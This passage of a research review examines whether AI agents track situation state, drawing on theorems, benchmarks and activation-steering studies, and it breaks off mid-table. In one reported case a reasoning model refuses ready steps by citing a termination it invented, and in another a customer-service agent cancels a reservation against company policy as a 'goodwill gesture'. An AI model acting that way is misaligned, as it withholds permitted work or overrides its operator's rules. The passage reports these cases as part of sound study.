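The other big assumption is that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. The proof uses only a small set of these goals, but the set includes the drawer goals for every state, action and outcome that one wants to recover. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents are good at some things and not at others, and that behaviour guarantees an accurate model only of the parts of the environment where the agent performs well. For example, an agent that handles one company's software flawlessly may not have an accurate model of another's.

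*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good average performance over a set of test goals instead of competence at every goal, and allows agents that choose partly at random. This is closer to how developers evaluate agents, but the guarantee is weaker. In the original theorem, the error approaches zero as goals get deeper, whereas in Nayebi's version part of the error bound depends only on the agent's average shortfall. If the agent falls 5% short of the best possible success rate, the bound never goes below 0.05, however deep the goals are. A high average score on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a partly wrong world model, and some models predict well with an incoherent map of the place they describe.

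### When the environment changes

An agent may have to deal with a new environment as well as new goals. Richens and Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what depends on what.

The phaser panel illustrates the difference. As long as nobody tampers with the panel, the light for the main accumulator is on whenever the accumulator is receiving energy and working. An agent that only needs to achieve different goals with this panel can treat the two facts as always going together. But to cope with someone fitting a light that is always on, the agent has to know that the light depends on the accumulator and not the other way round. Otherwise it may take the light as proof that the accumulator works.

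Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. To plan in an unchanged environment, an agent needs only the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, but these generally don't reveal which of two simultaneous facts depends on the other.

This result is more relevant to an agent in unfamiliar settings, but its condition is harder to meet. It applies to agents that perform well under many different changes, and an ordinary test includes only a handful. Passing such a test is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that an agent has causal knowledge.

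### When the agent can't see everything

The assumption that matters most for situation models is that the agent sees the current state at every step, so it never has to work out where things are. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a predictor of how the state changes, not as a representation of the state itself.

The goals in the proof don't test this ability either. After its first turn, the robot keeps pulling the drawer, whatever has happened so far. It doesn't need to count the openings, because it can't change the result. So an agent could pass every test in the proof and still be unable to keep track of what it has done.

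In real tasks, the agent often can't observe everything that matters. A file may have changed since the agent last opened it, or a door may be locked on the other side. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments, but the extension is weaker than the title suggests, as the paper partly acknowledges. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. With no time limit, the best strategy after the first choice is to move at random until the required events have happened. The agent needs the probabilities only to decide which alternative to bet on at the start. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

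*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on situation models. It considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in and has to find out from experience. Suppose the left switch lights the cellar in one building, and the right switch does in another. A robot that has already tried the switches now stands in front of them again. The view is the same in both buildings, but the correct action is different.

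If the robot's memory were the same in both buildings, it would act the same way in both and do badly in at least one. Yamin and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on how much its memories must differ, on a scale from 0, where the buildings leave identical memories, to 1, where the memories never coincide. Suppose the robot always reaches the switches and loses one point for choosing the wrong one. If it loses at most 0.1 points on average in each building, its memories must differ by at least 0.8, ignoring the discount for later rewards. If it loses half a point on average in each, the bound is zero, because a robot with no memory could do that well by tossing a coin to choose a switch.

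The same reasoning applies to the earlier instruction to put back whatever the agent moved. The agent is holding the milk, which was equally likely to have been on the windowsill or the table, and the kitchen now looks the same in both cases. If the agent's memory is also the same in both cases, it chooses the windowsill with the same probability q in each. It is right with probability q if the milk was on the windowsill and 1 − q if it was on the table, which averages to one half for any q. To do better, the agent must have kept some information about where the milk was.

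The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act well by sensing its surroundings without building representations of them. An agent can find the fridge this way because the fridge is still there, but it can't see where the milk used to be, and a perfect world model wouldn't reveal that either.

This argument needs no assumptions about depth or failure rates, but it shows only that the information must be somewhere in memory, not that the agent has organised it into a situation model. A language model's memory includes the text in its context window. If that text contains "picked up the milk from the windowsill", the memory already differs between the two cases, and the model can meet the weak standard by looking up the sentence when it needs to put the milk back. Nayebi reaches a similar limit for partly hidden environments, where good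 performance forces an agent's memory to distinguish two histories only if the tasks test the difference between them.

If the agent has moved the milk several times and swapped the labels on two shelves, it has to combine these events correctly, as in the object-swapping tests, because looking up one sentence isn't enough.

The case for the stronger standard comes from agents that can't keep their whole history. During a long task, an agent may replace its earlier record with a summary to save space. If it is then told to put everything back, it can do so only if the summary includes where each object started, so it must record those locations before knowing that it will need them.

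## Testing whether instruction following depends on tracking the situation

If an agent fails to put the milk back where it found it, it may have lost track of where the milk was, known but not used that information, or misunderstood the instruction. Researchers can start to separate these explanations by scoring what the agent knows and what it does on the same trials. They can then give it the correct state to see whether its actions improve. Finally, they can change its activations to see how that affects its actions.

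### Scoring the state and the action together

Suppose an agent does 200 kitchen tasks that each end with an instruction to put the milk back. The milk could have started in any of four places. At the end of each task, the researcher makes two copies of the conversation. In one copy, the agent carries out the instruction. In the other, it says where the milk was at the start. The copies have to be separate because an agent that has just written down the answer may act differently. Here are some invented results:

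| | Puts the milk in the right place | Puts the milk in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right starting place | 120 trials: the agent may have used the state to act | 30 trials: the agent could retrieve the state but didn't apply it, or misread the instruction |
| Names the wrong starting place | 10 trials: the agent guessed, relied on a schema (milk goes in the fridge) or misreported a state it had | 40 trials: the agent lost track, or the whole task was too hard |

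The agent acts correctly in 80% of the trials where it names the right place (120 of 150). In the other trials it acts correctly 20% of the time (10 of 50), slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four places. We'd expect this pattern if the action depends on the state. But long, confusing tasks could also produce it by making it harder both to name the right place and to act correctly.

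A format-only instruction, such as "Finish with a one-sentence report", works as a control because the agent can follow it without knowing about the milk. If the agent follows it in 98% of trials in both rows, the gap is specific to the instruction that requires knowing the milk's state. If compliance drops to 60% in the bottom row, the agent was probably struggling with the whole task.

A related control checks whether the agent did the right kind of thing, even if it got the details wrong. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) call this "instructional accuracy" in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. A model asked to name an animal's typical colour gets credit for naming any colour. In the kitchen, the agent would get credit for putting the milk in any of the four places.

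In each of the 40 trials in the bottom right cell, the agent named one of three wrong places and used one of the same three, so the two would match by chance about 13 times. If they match 35 times, that would be better evidence of dependence than the 80% and 20%, because the answer and the action would probably come from the same mistaken state.

The 30 trials in the top right cell are harder to interpret. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* warned that a model answers such questions separately from choosing its action. The question may have prompted the model to look up a fact it didn't look up when it acted. This is quite likely if models mostly assemble the state on demand.

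### An early test with ChatGPT

Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, tested only whether a model could report the state of a situation described to it. They told ChatGPT about ten boxes and ten keys. Each step described opening one box and taking one key. After several steps, ChatGPT had to report whether each box had been opened and each key taken. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 92% of the individual facts right, but all 20 right only 22% of the time.

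These two scores are more consistent than they look. If a model gets each fact right 92% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all 20 right about 19% of the time (0.92^20). The single-fact score can also be misleadingly high. Each step changes only two of the 20 facts, so a model that knew the previous state but ignored the latest step would get 90% of the facts right and never get all 20.

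The relevant score depends on the instruction. A model needs one fact to follow "take key 3 if you haven't already" but all of them to follow "put back whatever you moved."

Yang and Ettinger also replaced the names for boxes, keys and their states with random strings. This didn't consistently lower ChatGPT's scores, and with five examples it raised the whole-step score from 36% to 52%. Reversing the meaning of the answers did lower its scores. When "true" meant that a box had not been opened, for instance, ChatGPT got all 20 facts right at most 10% of the time with ordinary words and 12–20% of the time with random strings. Ignoring the new rule would have made nearly every fact wrong, but ChatGPT still got at least 69% of them right, so it hadn't ignored the rule.

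With the reversed wording, a model may represent that a box is open and still write the wrong value because it slips back into the usual meaning of "true". This error would count as a wrong state in the two-by-two table. Researchers should therefore ask about the state in the plainest format they can and save unusual wordings for the instruction.

In another version, the researchers left out the early steps and started ChatGPT from the state they would have produced. Its whole-step score rose from 22% to 46% with two examples and from 36% to 60% with five. So ChatGPT's difficulty came largely from the number of updates rather than the complexity of the state. As the steps went on, errors increased mostly for boxes and keys that the latest step hadn't affected, where ChatGPT either kept an old mistake or changed a fact for no reason.

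This version of ChatGPT is three years old, and the study never asked it to act on the state.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, the instructions can be part of the situation the model has to track. A user may ask for a report, later limit it to one page, and then decide that it should be a letter. To follow these instructions, the model has to know which requirements still apply.

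*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models in simulated conversations where the details of a task arrived over several turns, using six kinds of writing and coding-style generation tasks. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they got one complete instruction. Most of the drop came from the models becoming less reliable, and a smaller part came from a decline in their best performance. Models that went wrong early in a conversation tended not to recover.

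Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models could have done the task but misjudged what the user wanted, rather than losing track of the conversation. They report that their method for addressing this mismatch greatly reduced the losses across a range of models.

The overall drop fits both explanations, but the two-by-two test could help separate them. A researcher could copy the conversation just before the model's final answer and ask the model to list the requirements that still apply. If the list omits the one-page limit, the model probably lost track of it. If the list is correct but the report runs to three pages, the model failed to apply what it could retrieve. Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts that the requirements on many lists would be correct, but that the model would misjudge which details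 the user had yet to supply or would want.

### Giving the agent the correct state

If an agent fails only because it loses track of the task state, showing it the correct state should fix the problem. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* by changing how the state reached the model while keeping the task and model the same.

In each episode, the agent gets a plan for a project, such as buying equipment, in which some steps have to wait for others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes some of the prerequisites. The agent should carry out each step once, when the user asks for it, and only if its prerequisites are complete. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and the number of the user's current work order, so a program can score every action by exact matching.

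Each episode includes traps. The user twice asks for a step too early, twice mentions a finished step as though it still needed doing, and once asks about the cancelled step. The user also gives one genuine order to redo a step, so an agent can't succeed by refusing to repeat any step.

The researchers compared four conditions:

- Transcript: the agent has the plan and the conversation so far.
- Checklist: every message from the user also comes with an exact list of which steps are done, ready, blocked or cancelled.
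- Directive: the message instead comes with one line about what the state implies for this request, for example that the step is already done and the agent shouldn't redo it.
- Enforcement: the agent gets the same line, and a gate refuses any action that violates the state.

These success rates are for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, over 128 episodes per condition. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistakes. The 15-step plans also had more prerequisites.

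| Condition | 10 steps | 10 steps, reasoning each turn | 15 steps | 15 steps, reasoning each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Without reasoning, the exact checklist helped, but the agent still failed almost half of the ten-step episodes. A directive stating what the state implied helped much more. On ten-step plans, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained little from the checklist (0.25 to 0.32) and a lot from the directive (0.68).

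The 0.98 for enforcement is almost no evidence about the model, because the gate does the tracking. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simple program that remembers nothing and tries to carry out every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The relevant comparison for instruction following is therefore among the first three rows.

### Does the checklist really help so little?

The agent did better on a typical turn than the success rates suggest, because each ten-step episode had 16 scored turns and one error was enough to fail the episode. It handled 91% of these turns correctly with only the transcript and 96% with the checklist.

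The scoring also penalizes some refusals, because it counts a step as carried out if the agent writes that the step was cancelled and cites its code and the current work order. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting lines inside explicit refusals, success on the ten-step plans rose to 0.50 with the transcript, 0.79 with the checklist and 0.90 with the directive. By this measure, the checklist provides most of the improvement, and the gap between the checklist and the directive is no longer statistically reliable.

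A version with real tools helps settle which scoring is fairer, because an agent either calls a tool or doesn't. Over 50 ten-step episodes, Qwen3-235B succeeded 34% of the time with the transcript, 62% with the checklist and 96% with the directive. So when the agent really acts, it still does much worse with a correct checklist than with the directive.

But the gap came from different mistakes. With tools, the checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2 across the 50 episodes. Most of the remaining errors were steps the agent carried out too early (20) or without a request (12). The agent carried out the early steps even though the checklist listed their unfinished prerequisites.

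The directive also supplies more than the state, because to write it the system has to work out which step the user's message refers to. To test whether identifying the step accounted for the benefit, Zhang and colleagues added a line to the checklist that named the step but gave no instruction. For Qwen3-235B on ten-step plans, success fell from 0.52 with a checklist shown only in the latest message to 0.34 with the added line. For the smaller model on 15-step plans, it rose from 0.27 to 0.51. Naming the step therefore doesn't reliably help, and most of the directive's benefit seems to come from telling the agent what to do.

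Even that depended on where the instruction appeared. When the researchers moved the directive from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, success on ten-step plans dropped from 0.84 to 0.39, although the information was the same.

### The trap turn

One ten-step episode shows how an agent can repeat a step that its checklist marks as done. At turn 15, the agent obtains an insurance certificate for a delivery. At turn 20, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work order number, but doesn't ask it to redo anything. Under the plan, the agent should carry out each step once and, if the user mentions that step again, only confirm that it is done.

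With only the transcript, the agent obtains the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it writes that the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then obtains the certificate again. With the directive, it cites the earlier work order and says there is nothing more to do.

The second case belongs in the top right cell of the two-by-two table, since the agent reports the state correctly but takes the wrong action. However, a new work order number could make the request look like a new order. The researchers had three sessions of Claude Fable 5 judge a sample of 94 of these requests, and for 90 of them, at least two sessions read the request as a mention of finished work. No people judged the sample. Removing the plan's sentence about doing each step once also lowered success with the transcript on the same requests from 0.38 to 0.30. Some of these failures may therefore come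 from how the agent interpreted what the user meant.

The researchers then replayed 248 of these turns for Qwen3-235B. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing and measured how often the agent repeated the finished step. They did the same for 100 turns in the version with tools.

| Change | Repeats the step, written line | Repeats the step, tool call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
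| Add the checklist to the user's message | 10% | 2% |
| Add the checklist to the system prompt | 21% | 9% |
| Add the directive to the user's message | 1% | 0% |
| Rewrite the agent's earlier record of the step as prose | 36% | 8% |
| Erase the agent's earlier reply about the step | 79% | 13% |

The last two rows show that, in the written version, the agent recognised finished work mainly from the reply it had written when it carried out the step. Removing that reply made a far bigger difference than adding an accurate checklist.

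The replies also suggest why the agent went wrong. In one set of 52 repeats without the checklist, 42 never mentioned that the step was already done. The agent named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete and carried it out. It checked whether the step was possible, but not whether it was still necessary. Knowing that a step is finished and repeating it anyway is a different error, but scoring only the action can't distinguish the two.

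In 58 of its 103 repeats, the smaller model first wrote that the step was done and then wrote the booking line anyway. But when carrying out a step meant calling a tool, it repeated finished steps only 2% of the time. It had probably been writing the booking line to refer to the step rather than to carry it out. Results can therefore fall in the top right cell of the table simply because the format makes it easy to act by accident.

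### Records the agent writes, and records that are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own list of completed steps, which nobody checked for errors. Its success rate was 0.70 on 10-step episodes and 0.79 on 15-step ones, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 with the exact checklist. They suggest that writing down the state influences an agent more than reading it does. They may be right, but the advantage nearly disappears under the more lenient scoring (0.81 and 0.80 with its own list, against 0.79 and 0.77 with the exact checklist).

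This condition includes something close to a format-only control. The agent followed the instruction to keep a list in all 256 episodes but failed about a quarter of them. When it wrongly repeated a step at a trap, it had already marked that step as done in its own list in 44 of 46 cases. So the agent could still follow instructions in general, and it usually still had the relevant fact.

A list of relevant passages was a poor substitute for the state. When the researchers replaced most of the transcript with past exchanges that resembled the current request, or with notes from a commercial-style memory system called Mem0, the agent succeeded in at most 2 of 128 episodes. Passages that resemble the request don't include everything that happened later, such as a cancellation.

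If correct information about the state improves an agent's actions, false information should make them worse. The researchers introduced errors into the state behind the enforcement gate. With an average of 0.8 errors per episode, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72, and with 1.9 errors it fell to 0.41. The gate's refusals caused some of the failures, but more often the agent obeyed a directive that falsely treated a step as done, even though the transcript showed that it wasn't. This is good evidence that what the agent reads about the state affects what it does. It also suggests that the agent wasn't checking the directive against a reliable state of its own.

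Misunderstanding the request has a similar effect. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system sometimes matched them to the wrong step. Over 64 episodes, the success rate with the directive fell from 0.92 to 0.58, while the rate with the checklist hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61). The agent could interpret the new wording from the transcript, but it followed the wrong directive.

### When the agent reasons before each turn

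Reasoning before each turn made the checklist less important. On ten-step plans, Qwen3-235B's success rate was 0.80 with or without the checklist. The reasoning may have let it work out the same information from the transcript. On the more complicated 15-step plans, the checklist still raised success from 0.63 to 0.88.

Reasoning didn't help when the instructions left out the sentence about doing each step once. Without it, Qwen3-235B succeeded in only 29% of ten-step episodes, even with reasoning and the transcript. The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, which needed a clear instruction but didn't need to be given the state. With reasoning and only the transcript, it succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without that sentence and in all 32 with it. The leading models of late 2026 may well be similar, but 32 episodes from one kind of task can't establish that.

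Reasoning also introduced some new errors. In nine cases, Qwen3-235B refused to carry out a step that was ready, on the grounds that the project had been terminated. The conversation contained no mention of a termination, so the model was acting consistently with a state it had made up.

### A benchmark where the order reverses

In the project episodes, the state and the request together determine the right action. PM-Bench, a test of remembering to do things later, requires more judgement. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps and has to select each task when it becomes due. A task can become due because of something in the text, the time or information that the agent has to request. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of selected tasks that were due with the share of due tasks that the agent selected.

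| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own list | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate refuses tasks judged not due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The checklist did at least as well here as the stronger interventions. The directives depended on a judge, a separate call to the same model that decided which tasks were due. For Qwen3-235B, only 72% of the tasks the judge announced were actually due, but the agent followed the announcements anyway. For the smaller model, the judge found only 37% of the due tasks, so the gate blocked about 17 correct selections per run. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the smaller differences in the table may not hold for other weeks.

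The checklist recorded what each task was waiting for, but the agent still had to check whether that had happened. With the checklist, Qwen3-235B missed all 15 tasks that depended on information it had to request. Even a correct list of plans is an incomplete situation model because it leaves out what is happening now.

The researchers also tested the method on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent has to follow a company's policy while serving a simulated customer. Qwen3-235B passed 39% of the tasks unaided, 52% when it saw the facts relevant to the policy, 49% when it got a warning it could override, and 54% when a gate blocked violations. The last three results are too close to rank. The gate made little difference to the smaller model, which passed 73% without it and rarely tried to break the rules the gate enforced.

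In one of the cases where a warning was overridden, the agent had a different reason for acting against what it knew. It acknowledged that a reservation didn't qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation. A better situation model wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent already had the relevant facts and put the customer's request ahead of the company's rule.

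### Changing the activations

Describing the current state to an agent in words also changes its prompt, which can affect the agent in other ways. Editing its activations leaves the prompt unchanged. The clearest activation-editing experiments use a much simpler task than managing a project.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs of words, each linking an entity to an obligation, followed by 64 random tokens. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "The task for the lock is". The researchers trained a probe to identify the right obligation from the activations at the end of the question. They focused on the trials where the model answered wrongly.

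On those trials, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight obligations at random. Its accuracy was no better than chance for the weakest models but reached 65% for OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about another entity, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting which words were in the text.

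They then tried to repair the errors by steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction:

new activations = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × u

Here h is the original list of activations and ‖h‖ is its length as a vector. The direction u, which has length 1, points from the obligation the model chose towards the one the probe identified. If the two obligations are the same, the researchers leave the activations alone. The method never uses the correct answer. Steering raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, but it also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong, depending on the model.

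Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, repeated this on versions of Pythia saved at different points in its training. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they compared pushes towards the correct answer, towards the probe's answer and in a random direction:

| Training step | Errors | Repaired, correct answer | Repaired, probe's answer | Repaired, random direction |
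|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By the end of training, steering towards the probe's answer fixed 64% of the errors and raised accuracy over all trials from 32% to 75%. At step 8,000, it had slightly lowered accuracy because it introduced more errors than it fixed, though steering towards the correct answer already worked well. Part of the later improvement may therefore come from the probe's answers becoming more accurate, but the saved results don't show how much.

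### Why a repaired error doesn't show what went wrong

Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why these results don't show that the model has the right answer internally but fails to output it.

Suppose a model has to choose between "lock" and "queue" and picks the word with the higher score. It always gives "lock" a score of 0, and it gives "queue" −2 when "lock" is right and −1 when "queue" is right. The model will always answer "lock", and whenever that is wrong, a probe might correctly read "queue" from its activations. The output scores also contain this information, because anyone who knew the pattern could infer from a −1 that the answer was "queue". The model still answers wrongly because it only picks the higher score, and −1 is lower than 0.

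To see whether real models lose the information, the researchers trained one classifier on the fully trained Pythia model's final activations and another on its scores for the possible answers. If information were lost between the activations and the scores, the first classifier should have done better. On 193 errors, the first was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, with no reliable difference on a more sensitive measure. This result doesn't support the idea that the correct obligation disappears at the last step, though the test might have missed a small loss because the classifiers had only about 20 training examples for each possible answer.

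A successful repair doesn't show how the unedited model works, either. The random pushes show that the direction of the push matters, but pushing the model towards the right answer may give it a preference that it never formed from its own representation.

The researchers began with the puzzle of why coding agents often fail even after finding files they need to change. In one set of runs with gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 28% of attempts to fix a software repository ended without any edit. In another collection of 11,583 attempts, agents found 68% of the files that needed changing when they failed, not far below the 81% they found when they succeeded. In 27% of the failures, the agent opened a file that it needed to change but never edited it.

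An agent that opens the faulty file without editing it looks like another case of having the information and not acting on it. A probe on gpt-oss-20B found the right obligation in 73% of the model's errors on the word-pair task. But the two findings come from separate experiments, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say it is still an open question whether they are linked. The agent may not realise that the file contains the fault, or may have run out of time. Testing their explanation would require finding a representation of the unfinished edit, changing it and seeing whether the agent then makes the edit.

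The word pairs also never change during a trial, so a model only has to bind words to each other. When the researchers applied their method to the box task, the probes were right about a box's initial contents 54–87% of the time, but right about its contents after the changes at most 29% of the time. On programs that changed a variable's value, probes recovered the current value in some cases where the model got it wrong, but they never did better than the model's own output scores.

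### Separating the instruction from the state

Changing a model's answer to a question about obligations is different from changing how it follows an instruction. To test whether instruction following depends on tracking the situation, a researcher needs to edit the model's representation of the situation while keeping the instruction fixed, and separately edit the instruction while keeping that representation fixed.

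Work by Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggests that this is possible in principle. They copied the activations at the last word of an instruction into a prompt that contained only the item to work on, such as an animal. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible answers. The models had therefore formed a representation of the instruction before they read what to apply it to. Copying two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each alone, so a researcher who edits one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that a layer doesn't represent the instruction.

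Heo and colleagues (2024) studied whether they could isolate one dimension of a model's activations that produces instruction-following behaviour. Such a signal could help predict whether a model will comply, but it wouldn't replace a test of whether the model is tracking the situation. At the trap turn, the agent that obtained the second certificate was carrying out what it took to be an order, so a compliance signal might have looked normal even though the agent was doing the wrong thing.

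The experiment still needed would give an agent a conditional instruction, such as "If the certificate is missing, obtain it", and an unrelated format instruction. A researcher would edit the agent's activations so that a probe classifies the certificate as missing, then check whether the agent obtains it and still follows the format instruction. If the edit changes only whether the agent obtains the certificate, the agent was using its representation of the certificate's state to carry out the conditional instruction.

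### Who has to keep track

Correct information about the state usually improved these agents' actions, while false information made their actions worse. But an agent with correct information can still fail to follow instructions if it doesn't check that information, applies the wrong rule, misunderstands the request or gives in to someone who wants an exception.

The agent also doesn't always have to track the state itself. The program that remembered nothing succeeded almost every time because the gate tracked the state for it. This worked because the researchers knew in advance that what mattered was whether each step was done, blocked or cancelled. If nobody has listed the relevant facts beforehand, a gate can't check them, and the agent has to work out what to track.

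## Following instructions in unfamiliar environments

An agent that has put the milk back in the fridge a hundred times may be tracking where it found the milk or just following a routine. The two lead to different actions only when the milk starts somewhere else, so we couldn't tell which it was doing from another hundred successes with the milk starting in the fridge.

A high score on a familiar task can require even less than that. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

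### A taxi that loses its place

Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The models were not given a map, but almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

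| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would include at least one. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model trained on shortest routes fail.

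The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions, and they concluded that the model was very far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's activations and found that it did have an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the model chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, and in none of them without the edit.

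The model's record of the taxi's location failed. Detours often left the taxi far from its destination after many moves, which almost never happened in training. In those conditions, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model sometimes confused that intersection with another. Many of these mistakes still led to legal turns, because the model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so counting legal turns misses them.

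In the terms used here, the random-walk model had a good world model and an unreliable situation model. For the model trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably identify the taxi's location at only 13% of intersections, so it seems to have had a poor world model as well as an unreliable situation model. Both models failed under heavy detours, and it's impossible to tell from the failures alone whether the world model or the situation model was at fault.

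Losing track of its location explains only part of the random-walk model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, the model's success rate under heavy detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

### Planets without gravity

Changing the question can expose a weakness that changing the route doesn't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily, since Newton's law says that

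force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

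They turned this into a general test. They trained a model on many small new tasks whose answers depended only on the current state, then checked whether it treated two histories alike when they led to the same state and differently when they didn't. Models trained on Othello did badly. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one. Probes had recovered the state of nearly every square from another Othello model, so a model can apparently hold information about the board without relying on it to learn a new task.

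The orbit result depended partly on the format of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were next to each other. They gave a similar model ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training. The model fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler had, when it had a long record of past positions, but it represented forces, as Newton had, when it could use only the most recent ones. So transformers can learn Newton's law, but accurate predictions of familiar orbits don't show whether a model has learned it.

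### Mistakes in a simulated kitchen

These models each learned from one kind of data, whereas language models already know a lot about kitchens, so we might expect them to cope better with a new one. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six language models on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 262 objects. Each model wrote its whole plan in advance, then a program carried it out and recorded two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is an action that is impossible at that point. A latent failure goes unnoticed but spoils the result, such as cutting salad on a board that has just held raw chicken.

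The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made at least one mistake in 83 of its 100 plans. GPT-5.4 did so in 87 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 89. The three open models failed in nearly all of theirs. Every model had more immediate failures than latent ones.

Most immediate failures involved the agent's physical limits. The agent can hold only one object, but a plan might have it pick up an egg while it is holding a bowl. Lu and colleagues list these failures separately from "state tracking errors", such as opening a fridge that is already open. But what the agent is holding is also part of the state, so counting only the "state tracking errors" will underestimate how often the models lost track of the state.

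The researchers also changed GPT-5.4's prompt to see which instructions helped:

| Added to the prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for safety hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state prevented most of the impossible actions but none of the latent failures, even though Lu and colleagues attribute most latent failures to not tracking how contamination spreads. GPT-5.4 may have tracked its hands and the cupboard doors but not bacteria until the prompt mentioned hazards. A situation model helps only if it includes the relevant facts. The combined prompt's advantage may be overstated, because GPT-5.4 also used more reasoning effort with it than with the original prompt.

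Writing the plan in advance made the task unusually hard. When GPT-5.4 instead received feedback after each action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, while latent failures rose to 1.98. An agent finds out immediately that it can't pick up the egg, but it can't tell a contaminated board from a clean one by looking.

### Why another benchmark found so few state errors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. The assistants had to notice problems in the user's records, such as an insurer reporting an unpaid premium that the bank shows as paid, and resolve them before a deadline. Success rates ranged from 24% for Grok to 62% for GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers gave each of 1,936 failures one label:

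| Main problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
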